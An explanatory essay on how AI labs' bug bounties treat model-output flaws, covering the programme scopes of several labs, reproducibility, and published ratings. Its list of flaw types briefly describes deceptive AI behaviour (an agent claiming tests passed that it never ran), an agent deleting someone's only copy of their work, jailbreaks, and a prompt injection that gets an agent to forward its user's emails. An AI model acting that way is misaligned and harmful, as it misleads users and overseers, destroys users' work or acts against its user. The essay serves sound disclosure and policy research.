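# How to judge an AI lab's bug bounty for model outputs and what the lab learns from reports

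## What a bug bounty for model outputs is, and how it differs from one for security

A bug bounty is a programme in which an organisation pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws in its products. The organisation sets a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the programme covers. Most bounties are for security vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone reach data, accounts or functions without authorisation. In recent years some AI labs have also begun to pay for, or at least invite, reports about what their models say and do. A chatbot that tells a patient to ignore a symptom can do harm even when all the software around it works as intended. The bad advice is an output flaw, meaning a flaw in a model's behaviour that can appear even when nobody has broken into anything.

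### Two reports to the same lab

Suppose a lab receives two reports. One user has found a way to see someone else's chats. Another has found that the lab's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice about a fifth of the time when asked a certain kind of question.

Something close to the chat leak happened in March 2023, when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from other people's chat histories. Its engineers traced the problem to redis-py, an open-source library that the servers used to fetch stored user data over shared connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could pick it up. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers on a patch, added a check that the returned data matched the user requesting it, and notified people whose payment details might have leaked. Triage, the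 sorting of incoming reports by validity, severity and responsible team, is fairly easy for a bug like this because nobody disputes that strangers should not read each other's chats. Engineers can also fix the cause once they find it.

The medical report is harder to assess from the start. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* describes a similar case, in which assessors found safety concerns in 8 of 40 answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Five of the eight failed to refer patients for further examination. If a reporter sent this to the lab, the triage team might ask one of the questions once and get a good answer. After more tries they would see some bad ones, and would then have to decide whether those breach any policy.

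If the lab accepts the report, it needs a mitigation, meaning any change that makes the flaw rarer or less harmful. It could retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, or change the product so that such questions lead to a referral. Probably none of these brings the rate to zero, so someone must decide what rate is acceptable. Even after a fix, a differently worded question may expose the same weakness (a variant), or the old behaviour may come back in a later model (a recurrence).

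### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source form for reporting AI problems to several organisations at once. The paper defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is the paper's broadest term, and a flaw need not involve malice or harm. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

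They define hazard and vulnerability in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term, while security professionals use the second for threats to software. The FLARE-AI form distinguishes them more practically, by whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. By that test, the chat leak is a vulnerability and the medical advice is mostly a hazard. The leak becomes an incident once a stranger's data appears on someone's screen, and the advice becomes one once a patient is harmed by following it.

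The word "implicit" makes this definition of a flaw broader than the earlier one in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which covered unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the design. Under the earlier definition, the less a developer documents, the fewer behaviours count as flaws. The paper notes that Meta's Llama 2 came with an extensive model card (the document that describes a model's purpose and limits) while Mistral's was sparse, so the same behaviour could be reportable in one model and not in the other.

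Bounty rules often refer to two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden questions. Prompt injection is text that a third party plants, for instance on a web page, to make a user's AI agent act against the user. It is closer to an ordinary security problem because the attacker targets another person.

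### Four channels for a report

A lab may run a paid public bounty, whose scope anyone can read, or a paid private one, whose participants it invites or selects, often under a non-disclosure agreement. It may also have an unpaid disclosure policy, which sets out how it receives reports and when a reporter may publish. Such policies often include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith and within the rules. The product may also have a button for reporting an answer.

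The button is the easiest to find and conveys the least information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried Google's thumbs-down option, which lets a user label a response as unsafe. They got no acknowledgement, couldn't track the report, and had nowhere to describe a method rather than a single response. Someone with the medical finding could flag eight bad answers this way but could not easily tell the lab that there had been 40 attempts. A lab might still find the pattern by pooling many users' clicks, but an outsider cannot tell whether it does.

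Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. About 40% ran a paid bounty, ten of them privately, and 16% had an unpaid policy. Another 21 vendors gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no public channel. The sample extends well beyond the famous labs to data-science platforms and makers of small AI applications. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no public channel.

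Having a channel is a long way from accepting output flaws through it. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI issues in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies placed each kind of issue in or out of scope:

| Kind of issue | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
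| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the direction is clear enough. Almost any bounty program would accept a report of the chat leak, but it might well reject one about the medical advice.

### Why output flaws are harder to handle

The most basic difficulty is that a model can answer the same question differently each time. If one answer in five is dangerous and the attempts are independent, an engineer who asks five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The engineer would need 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. The reporter's figure is also uncertain. If 8 answers out of 40 were bad, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 10.5% to 34.8%. Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI issues. For prompt injection, OpenAI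 (2026) requires an attack to work at least half the time, so one that works one time in five would not qualify.

A single bad answer is weak evidence, since everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compare this to spam filtering, where one missed email is of little use to the vendor but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting.

A contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 put this distinction into practice. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400. Judges most often rejected reports for giving one example of a known failure and no evidence of a systematic one. During the first day, the judges introduced payments of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic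 failures. By that evening they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because participants could mass-produce them. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not show only the attempts in which the model failed.

People may also disagree about whether an output is wrong. McGregor and colleagues found that the harmfulness of an answer sometimes depended on what the user wanted it for, and that some material is taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. In medicine, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, found only moderate agreement among clinicians on whether advice was safe (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though they agreed more on the other measures.

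The number of answers a lab counts as flawed can vary several-fold with the label it uses. In a study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, an older Claude model gave "problematic" answers to 21.6% of patients' questions and "unsafe" ones to 5%, so a lab that acts only on unsafe answers has far fewer to fix. Where to draw the line is therefore a policy choice, and a lab can dismiss a report by classifying the behaviour as expected. Seven vendors in Piao and colleagues' sample excluded some AI issues on that basis.

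Developers can also seldom fix a flaw in a model's outputs by patching one line of code, though I would not overstate this difference from security bugs. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. They add that users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, so they may not know when a flaw has been fixed.

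Some output flaws do have a specific cause. The judges at DEF CON found that when OLMo's safety filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This setting made jailbreaks easier, and engineers could change it without retraining. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise dispute Google's view that jailbreaks need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

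A mitigation can cause harm by blocking useful answers. A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous answer about medicines will probably also block a parent's question about an ordinary dose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it asked users to report both false positives and false negatives from the content filter. Anyone judging a fix needs to know both rates, since a model that refuses every medical question would pass a test for dangerous advice.

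The same flaw may affect several labs' models. The orthodontic assessors found safety concerns in 6 of 40 answers from ChatGPT, 8 from Claude, 17 from Copilot and 25 from Gemini. Software flaws can also affect several companies, but the redis-py bug was in a shared library, so its maintainers could fix it for everyone with one patch. No single patch can fix separately trained models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the reporter has to contact each lab separately.

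### From security bounties to the first payments for jailbreaks

Security researchers had institutions for this kind of work long before chatbots. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has received vulnerability reports and coordinated fixes between vendors since 1988. Commercial platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd later made it easy for a company to run a bounty.

Twitter applied the bug bounty format to algorithmic bias in 2021. Users had complained in October 2020 about the model that cropped pictures in their feeds by predicting where people would look. From 30 July to 6 August, Twitter let anyone with a HackerOne account examine the model for harms, for prizes that Tech Brew (2021) put at $7,000 in total. The winner showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, and another entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic script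 in memes. In *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Twitter staff wrote that the grading rubric was the hardest part because it had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover harms nobody had listed. They also concluded that the model had often learned its biases from its training data. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment's openness but said it fell far short of addressing the harms.

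OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* offered $500 in credits for useful feedback on problematic outputs during December 2022. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported that the bug bounty OpenAI opened the following April excluded such outputs. OpenAI explained that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it directed reports of them to an unpaid form so its researchers could use them to improve the model. This description is largely right for the medical case, but it is a weaker argument against paying, since the DEF CON judges paid for evidence of systematic failure without requiring a discrete bug.

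*Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) extended Google's bounty to attacks specific to generative AI. By August 2024, Anthropic was already running an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its public models. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a safeguard system the company had not yet released. Anthropic avoided part of the definitional problem by specifying in advance that a jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

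### Two separate questions

An outsider can usually tell, at least in part, from a lab's published rules whether it has a bug bounty that covers model outputs, but most of the evidence on whether the lab learns from the reports is inside the company. In September 2025, researchers at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute cautioned that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

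Twitter's contest shows how easily the two questions are confused. The company published its findings and moved away from automatic cropping, but it had begun that change in May 2021, two months before the contest opened. The change is therefore weak evidence that Twitter learned from the contest. Using the new rubric in internal risk assessments, as it promised, would be better evidence, but an outsider would need to see the assessments to confirm it.

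## Finding out which model outputs a lab's programme covers

A lab's rules on model outputs are rarely all in one place. OpenAI has a public security bounty, a public safety bounty, a private bounty for biological questions, a feedback form for model behaviour and a policy on how it numbers vulnerabilities. Someone who finds only the security bounty will wrongly conclude that OpenAI pays nothing for output flaws, while someone who finds only the safety bounty may wrongly expect money for an ordinary jailbreak.

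### How to read a lab's rules

The first step is to collect every page on which the lab invites reports. Piao and colleagues did this for their 264 vendors by searching security.txt files (standard files in which websites list their security contacts), three bounty platforms and ordinary search results, then checking each company's own site. They may still have missed some channels, but they reason that someone with something to report would probably have missed them too. Help pages are also worth searching. For example, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which explains how the company pays for jailbreaks, is in Claude's help centre, separate from the company's security policies.

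Comparing all the pages also reveals contradictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) directs jailbreak reports to a user-safety mailbox, but the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty list a different mailbox for model bugs. The newer address is probably the better one to use, but a reporter who found only the older policy wouldn't know about it.

It helps to record the date of each page and the exact model and product in scope, because these can change quickly, as they did in OpenAI's biology bounty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) covered only GPT-5 and required a single prompt that would make the model answer ten biological and chemical questions. Eight months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five biological questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool, so a jailbreak of the same model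 in ordinary ChatGPT was out of scope. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and announced that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after the 27th. The company promised to tell participating researchers about later changes, which leaves everyone else unsure what the programme covers once a newer model is out.

Anthropic avoids this problem by giving participants in its jailbreak programme free access to a copy of its most advanced model and the filters live on it, so the programme's scope changes with each release.

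Coverage can depend as much on the product as on the model. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer Copilot in browsers, in Windows, on phones and on two messaging services. Microsoft asks researchers to test from a personal account and tells them to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from Copilot may therefore have to work out whether the fault lies in the model or in what Microsoft built around it, which an outsider usually can't do.

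The next step is to read the exclusions before the inclusions, because programmes tend to describe a broad scope first and narrow it later. OpenAI introduces its safety bounty as a search for abuse and safety risks across its products, then rules out jailbreaks and any bypass of its content policy that has no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. When announcing its private AI bounty, Amazon mentions biases and unexpected behaviours among the things outside testers can find, but none of the programme's three focus areas includes bias.

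Exclusions can have exceptions, which are worth recording alongside them. OpenAI's security bounty page lists the content of model responses as "strictly out of scope", but OpenAI will pay if that content has a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. According to the same page, OpenAI may also occasionally reward academic research on model safety.

It is harder to tell whether a programme covers a category that its policy doesn't mention. The software company Atlassian treats any AI issue it doesn't list as ineligible, according to Piao and colleagues. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but has patched one in which a prompt injection let an attacker run arbitrary code. Unless the policy says how it treats unlisted issues, a missing category should be recorded as "not named" rather than "excluded".

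A reader can sort each kind of output flaw into one of four groups: paid, accepted unpaid, sent to another channel, or excluded. The two middle groups are easy to confuse. Microsoft usually pays nothing for harmful content, but researchers can report it through the same portal as security flaws by choosing "AI derived harm". OpenAI and Anthropic send such reports outside their security bounties, to a form and a mailbox respectively. Piao and colleagues call for research into which department reads these diverted reports. Until someone does that research, an outsider can't safely assume that a separate mailbox gets the same attention as a bounty queue.

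It helps to save a dated copy of every programme document. The web page that once announced the GPT-5.5 biology bounty now carries the July text from OpenAI (2026), so checking what the April round covered requires an older copy. Piao and colleagues used the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' change logs to reconstruct how programme policies had changed. They found 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, more than 57% of them to scope or eligibility. Microsoft makes its changes easier to trace than most vendors do by publishing a revision history, which records, for example, that it dropped "model manipulation" from its reward table in September 2025.

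### A fixed list of output flaws

Labs use different words for overlapping things, so it helps to bring the same list to every lab:

- **Dangerous-capability answers:** help with weapons or serious attacks that a person could not easily get elsewhere.
- **Prompt injection of agents:** for example, hidden text on a web page gets an agent to forward its user's emails.
- **Harmful agent actions without an attacker:** for example, an agent asked to tidy a folder deletes the only copy of someone's work.
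- **Privacy leaks:** the system reveals another person's data.
- **Advice that endangers users:** this includes bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm.
- **Bias:** people get worse or less fair treatment because of the group they belong to.
- **False statements:** the model gives wrong information, with or without invented sources.
- **Deceptive behaviour:** the model misleads a user about what it did or why, for instance by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them.

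"Jailbreak" is absent because it names a method rather than an output. The same jailbreak might produce a rude poem or instructions for growing a pathogen, and a lab whose policy excludes "jailbreaks" may still pay for a report of an output that one produced. Wording also matters. In Piao and colleagues' counts, vendors more readily accepted flaws described by the security goal they broke than flaws described by a fashionable label or by a consequence outside traditional security.

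### What the main programmes cover

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty publicly on 25 March 2026. Most of the programme concerns agents. It pays for prompt injections that reliably hijack a victim's agent, for agents that carry out disallowed actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, and for other harmful agent actions if the report shows plausible and material harm. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the products include the Atlas browser, Codex, Operator and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account restrictions, though these categories mostly protect the company.

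OpenAI may, at its discretion, reward other flaws that open a direct path to user harm if they also have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice a fifth of the time opens a direct enough path to harm, but the reporter would need to propose a discrete fix for a tendency spread across many differently worded questions. A report that traced the bad answers to one faulty instruction or a missing filter would have a better chance.

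The programme's start date is slightly uncertain. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates it to July 2025. Both dates could be right if the programme ran for some months before OpenAI announced it, but neither source gives that explanation.

OpenAI has a separate, private programme for jailbreaks, the Bio Bounty, which seeks a single method that gets the model to answer a predefined set of biosafety questions. Anthropic runs a similar programme through HackerOne. It pays for novel universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers to harmful biological questions despite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic shares the questions only with accepted participants.

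Anthropic's programme has covered fewer subjects as it has become more permanent. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* records that the August 2024 round covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A round in May 2025 covered only CBRN weapons and lasted about a week. The current programme has no end date and concentrates on biology, so a universal jailbreak that yields only cyberattack instructions doesn't meet its stated aim.

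Anthropic's public security bounty is a separate programme for flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and Anthropic invites people to email safety issues instead. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, which is surprising for a company that sells agents. Anthropic does welcome reports of ways to bypass the prompt where Claude Code, its coding agent, asks permission to run a command. But when users choose the mode that lets Claude Code edit files without asking, Anthropic holds them responsible if other software then executes those files.

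Google has excluded most reports about content from its bounty since the bounty first covered generative AI. In its October 2023 criteria, Google excluded harmful answers that anyone could find online and directed copyright complaints to a dedicated channel (Google, 2023). Both rules still appeared in a March 2025 copy of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope, though Google encouraged people to report them anyway.

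That account appears to conflict with the Effective Altruism Forum essay, which lists "rogue actions" caused by prompt injection as something Google pays for. Both can be right if Google pays for what an injection does to a victim and not for the injection itself. The essay's other paid categories fit that reading. They include leaks of a user's sensitive information, a calendar invitation that manipulates someone else's assistant, and convincing phishing pages that appear without a warning. Google does not pay for policy-violating content or hallucinations.

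Microsoft has the most detailed published list of harmful outputs. Its classification of AI flaws lists categories of content that it may investigate, including self-harm, hate speech, fairness, election integrity and CBRN information that isn't readily available to the public. Microsoft's bounty uses severity ratings to set awards, but these categories have none, and Microsoft lists content issues among the submissions that typically earn nothing. Medical advice is not a category of its own, but the self-harm category includes content encouraging behaviour that may lead to physical injury, so dangerous advice can be reported under it. Ordinary factual mistakes probably aren't covered, because the "information integrity" category requires an intent to deceive or manipulate. The separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot also lists inaccurate content among the issues for which Microsoft typically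 pays nothing.

Amazon opened an invitation-only programme for its Nova models in November 2025. It asked participants to look for prompt injections and jailbreaks with security impact, exploitable weaknesses in the models, and ways the models might help with harmful activities, including CBRN events. Everyone else can report security issues in Amazon's AI applications through its public bounty.

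xAI separates model behaviour from its bounty most plainly. In its security.txt file, xAI sends "model safety issues", with prompt injection and jailbreaking as examples, to a safety mailbox, and sends product security issues to its paid programme on HackerOne. The file expired on 7 June 2026, so anyone planning to rely on it should check for a newer one. xAI also differs from the other labs in treating prompt injection purely as a safety matter, even though an injected agent can leak data just as a conventional security hole can.

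### Coverage by kind of flaw

The table applies the fixed list to these programmes as of early December 2026. "Elsewhere" means the lab sends reports to another, unpaid channel, and "unpaid" means it accepts them through its main portal but doesn't normally pay for them. The last row gives the date of the rules used for each column, and the older ones most need rechecking. Google's column is based on SecurityWeek and the Effective Altruism Forum essay.

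| Output flaw | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Meta; Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability answers | Paid privately (biology) | Paid privately (biology) | Elsewhere | Unpaid | Paid privately | Elsewhere | Not checked |
| Prompt injection of agents | Paid | Not named | Paid if it harms a victim | Paid if it affects other users | Paid privately if it affects security | Elsewhere | Not checked |
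| Harmful agent actions, no attacker | Paid if harm is material | Not named | Unclear | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not checked |
| Privacy leaks | Paid | Paid if a security flaw | Paid | Paid | Paid if a security flaw | Paid if a security flaw | Not checked |
| Advice that endangers users | Case by case | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Unpaid | Not named | Not named | Not checked |
| Bias | Elsewhere | Elsewhere if a safety issue | Not named | Unpaid | Not named | Not named | Not checked |
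| False statements | Elsewhere | Elsewhere if a safety issue | Excluded | Unpaid if meant to deceive | Excluded | Not named | Not checked |
| Deceptive behaviour | Paid for some agent actions | Elsewhere if a safety issue | Elsewhere | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not checked |
| Date of rules | Nov 2025 to Jul 2026 | Mar and May 2026 | Oct 2025 | Oct 2026 | Nov 2025 | Expired Jun 2026 | |

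Meta and the Chinese labs are marked "Not checked" and may still have programmes. Piao and colleagues put Meta, along with Google and Microsoft, in the small group of vendors that actively encourage AI reports. They also quote Meta's policy as excluding issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Those two details aren't enough to fill in a column for Meta.

Some cells required judgement. OpenAI's entry for deceptive behaviour relies on the essay's summary of the safety bounty, which includes agents whose actions mislead the user. A report of a chatbot that only lies in conversation would probably go to the feedback form. Amazon's exclusion of false statements comes from a company policy, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that describes such issues as matters of responsible AI use with no clear security impact. For privacy leaks, "paid" mostly means that the lab pays when someone obtains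 data they weren't authorised to see. It is less certain that most of these labs would pay for a report of a model repeating a stranger's phone number from its training data, though Microsoft does rate the reconstruction of training records as a vulnerability.

The six companies pay mostly for outputs in the upper half of the table. None of them names bias or ordinary false statements as something it pays for. Dangerous advice is covered only by OpenAI's discretionary clause, and deception is covered only where an agent acts. These are among the harms ordinary users are most likely to meet. Far more people ask a chatbot about a rash or a dose of painkillers, for example, than about enhancing a pathogen.

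Public records of harm suggest a similar mismatch. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these entries, misinformation 15%, and privacy problems 11%. OpenAI appeared most often in the misinformation cases and Google in the discrimination cases. I put limited weight on the exact shares because the database depends heavily on news coverage. Journalists can see a racist chatbot answer, but a company may quietly fix a security hole before anyone writes about it. Still, the reporting bias would have to be very large for discrimination and misinformation to be a negligible part of the total.

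### Whether outputs belong in a bounty

Labs have given several reasons for excluding most outputs. One is that there is often nothing discrete to fix. OpenAI made that argument when it opened its security bounty in 2023, and applied a milder version in its 2026 safety bounty, which requires discrete remedies. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) says that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

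Another reason for exclusions is the number of minor reports and the work of sorting them. Almost anyone can get a model to say something crude, and OpenAI rules out jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts a search engine would find. Google also raises fairness between reporters. Its bounty rewards whoever reports a bug first, but two jailbreaks can look quite different and exploit the same weakness, so staff would struggle to decide which reports are duplicates. Piao and colleagues tallied vendors' stated reasons for exclusions and found that the most common was a lack of demonstrable impact, cited by eight vendors. Four cited low risk, and only two said they could not patch the problem.

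Google's remaining objection is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Microsoft applies the same reasoning when it refuses to pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. This makes sense when the user is the attacker, since people who trick a chatbot into insulting them have harmed nobody else. It doesn't make sense for dangerous advice. A patient who asks about medication and follows a bad answer is harmed in their own session without having attacked anything, so they don't clearly fit a rule that assumes an attacker and a separate victim.

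Critics answer the other objections with varying success. The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm should qualify, including scheming by the model and real help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. To reduce the work of triage, it suggests having language models grade submissions and publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, so that people waste less effort on ineligible ones. Publishing examples takes little effort and is hard to object to. Automated grading might help with obvious junk, but it would face the same disputes over what counts as harmful that human assessors do.

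Even this essay's proposal leaves out everyday false statements for now. It exempts harm from "simple user error", such as when someone relies on invented information in a critical situation despite the usual disclaimer. It would have labs start paying for hallucinations once they are so rare that internal testing no longer finds new ones. Waiting makes sense for a bounty, since paying for each instance of a common mistake would be expensive and teach the lab little. It also means that the medical case could, for now, fall outside even a critic's much wider programme.

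Piao and colleagues see merit on both sides. They point out that a spell-checker will improve the grammar of an abusive letter and nobody could submit that as a bug, so perhaps people expect AI companies to prevent more kinds of harm than other software makers. But they find it worrying that vendors ship products that they themselves say nobody can directly fix. They recommend that vendors keep tracking problems such as abuse and hallucination through dedicated channels, with a procedure for stopping a user, a chat or a whole feature when the harm becomes intolerable. This would justify the "elsewhere" cells in the table, provided that somebody acts on the reports sent there.

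The labs' private jailbreak programmes are probably the best evidence against a blanket exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks, even though a universal jailbreak is no more a discrete bug than bad medical advice is. The programmes fix the questions in advance and admit only selected participants, which deals with trivial reports and settles most arguments about impact before testing starts. Google moved some way in this direction in 2024, when it said that researchers kept asking it to include jailbreaks and that it planned targeted grants to study them.

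A lab could do much the same for dangerous advice. It could publish a set of patient questions, have clinicians define an unsafe answer, and pay anyone who finds a type of question on which the model fails more often than a stated rate. The DEF CON contest worked on a similar principle. Stating a rate would be awkward because the lab would have to commit to how much dangerous advice it considers acceptable. That may be one reason no lab in the table has tried this, though none of them says so.

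Some companies outside the big labs already accept reports of everyday flaws. In Piao and colleagues' sample, the travel site Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. Bugcrowd, whose platform hosts OpenAI's public bounties, has added data bias to the categories of flaw it offers its customers. These examples show that a company can describe biased outputs well enough to request reports of them, though not that such reports lead to better models.

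Researchers can also sell jailbreaks that the labs themselves won't buy. Mozilla runs a bounty called 0DIN, whose *Program Scope* offers payment for getting past the guardrails of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and others. It names no Chinese model, though it has an entry for "other models", and it excludes some subjects, such as illicit drugs for Claude. The reporter still has to make a model produce restricted content, so bad medical advice that a model gives without being jailbroken doesn't qualify. 0DIN's payments also don't count as coverage by the labs whose models it lists, since a lab that pays nothing for jailbreaks hasn't changed its policy when someone else buys them.

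## What existing ratings measure, and why they disagree

Three published comparisons cover some of the same programmes, and two of them reach opposite conclusions about Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, credited Anthropic with a paid bounty for jailbreaks and listed only an unpaid testing scheme for OpenAI. Five months later a group of academics gave OpenAI a point for its bug bounty and gave Anthropic a zero. The two groups mostly agreed on the facts but were asking different questions.

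### What each rating asks

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators, including one called "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities". This indicator covers whether developers offer structured incentives for finding and disclosing safety issues specific to the behaviour of AI models, though its title suggests conventional security. Of the three comparisons, this comes closest to measuring whether a lab pays for reports of output flaws.

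For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. A panel of seven outside experts then gave letter grades for whole domains. The bounty indicator belongs to the risk assessment domain, with five others, including tests for dangerous capabilities and external safety testing before release. The experts could weigh the six indicators as they liked, and nobody graded the bounties separately.

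The academics' rating is about disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concern reports from outsiders:

- **AI bug bounty:** whether the developer runs a public bounty "under which the model is in scope". The developer must publish what is in scope, what is out of scope, how to submit a report and what the rewards are.
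- **Responsible disclosure policy:** whether the developer explains how outsiders can report a model's flaws and what happens after they do, such as how long they must wait before publishing.
- **Safe harbour:** whether the developer discloses its policy on legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith.

A company can also earn each of these points by disclosing that it has no such programme or policy. This makes sense in an index of transparency, but readers can't tell from a score of 1 whether a company has a bounty, and Anthropic's score shows that they can't tell from a 0 either.

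Two members of the team scored every indicator independently, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussing the rest. The team then sent the draft scores to the companies, which could correct or add to the evidence. Stanford CRFM (2025), which publishes the index, lists OpenAI among the seven companies that wrote their own reports. The team wrote Anthropic's report, though Anthropic answered some of the team's questions.

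The third comparison is a survey by Longpre and colleagues, who reviewed 12 of the most prominently discussed reporting systems before designing the FLARE-AI form. Four belong to AI developers: the security reporting forms of Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's AI bounty form, and a separate OpenAI form for reporting content. The other eight belong to bodies such as incident databases and government agencies. For each system, the researchers recorded what it accepts, how many fields its form has, whether reporters can stay anonymous or publish, and whether the recipient coordinates with other organisations. They didn't combine these into a score.

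Five people, including Longpre and Klyman, co-wrote both the survey and the Transparency Index, so the two aren't fully independent. The survey's form was also built in collaboration with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose reporting channels the survey compares. Any agreement between the survey and the index would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, though these ties aren't a reason to distrust particular entries, which anyone can check against the forms.

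### What the raters found

The July 2025 evidence from the Future of Life Institute covered seven companies. Only Anthropic's entry described payment for jailbreaks, with up to $25,000 for a verified universal one. Google's programme accepted some attacks on models but excluded jailbreaks. Meta's bounties covered only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model. For OpenAI, the institute listed a December 2024 scheme that let safety researchers apply for early access to new models, with no payments announced. It recorded "None" for DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI.

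This format is useful because it records what a programme excludes. A reader can see that Google had a programme and that it didn't cover jailbreaks, whereas a yes-or-no score would have lost one of those facts.

The Transparency Index scores for Anthropic and OpenAI appear in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which also give the scorers' reasons:

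| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Scorers' reasons |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI bug bounty | 1 | 0 | OpenAI published its scope, exclusions and rewards; Anthropic's terms were not public |
| Responsible disclosure policy | 1 | 1 | Both had a policy that met the rule |
| Safe harbour | 1 | 1 | OpenAI's was unclear on model issues; Anthropic's excluded them openly |

Under the safe harbour scoring rule, protection should extend to AI flaws and shouldn't depend on the company's sole discretion. Anthropic's policy excluded model testing and content issues, and protected people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", acted in good faith. The scorers still awarded the point, apparently because a company can also earn it by clearly stating that protection is lacking. Someone who wants to test a chatbot for dangerous medical advice therefore shouldn't take either company's score of 1 as a promise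 of legal protection.
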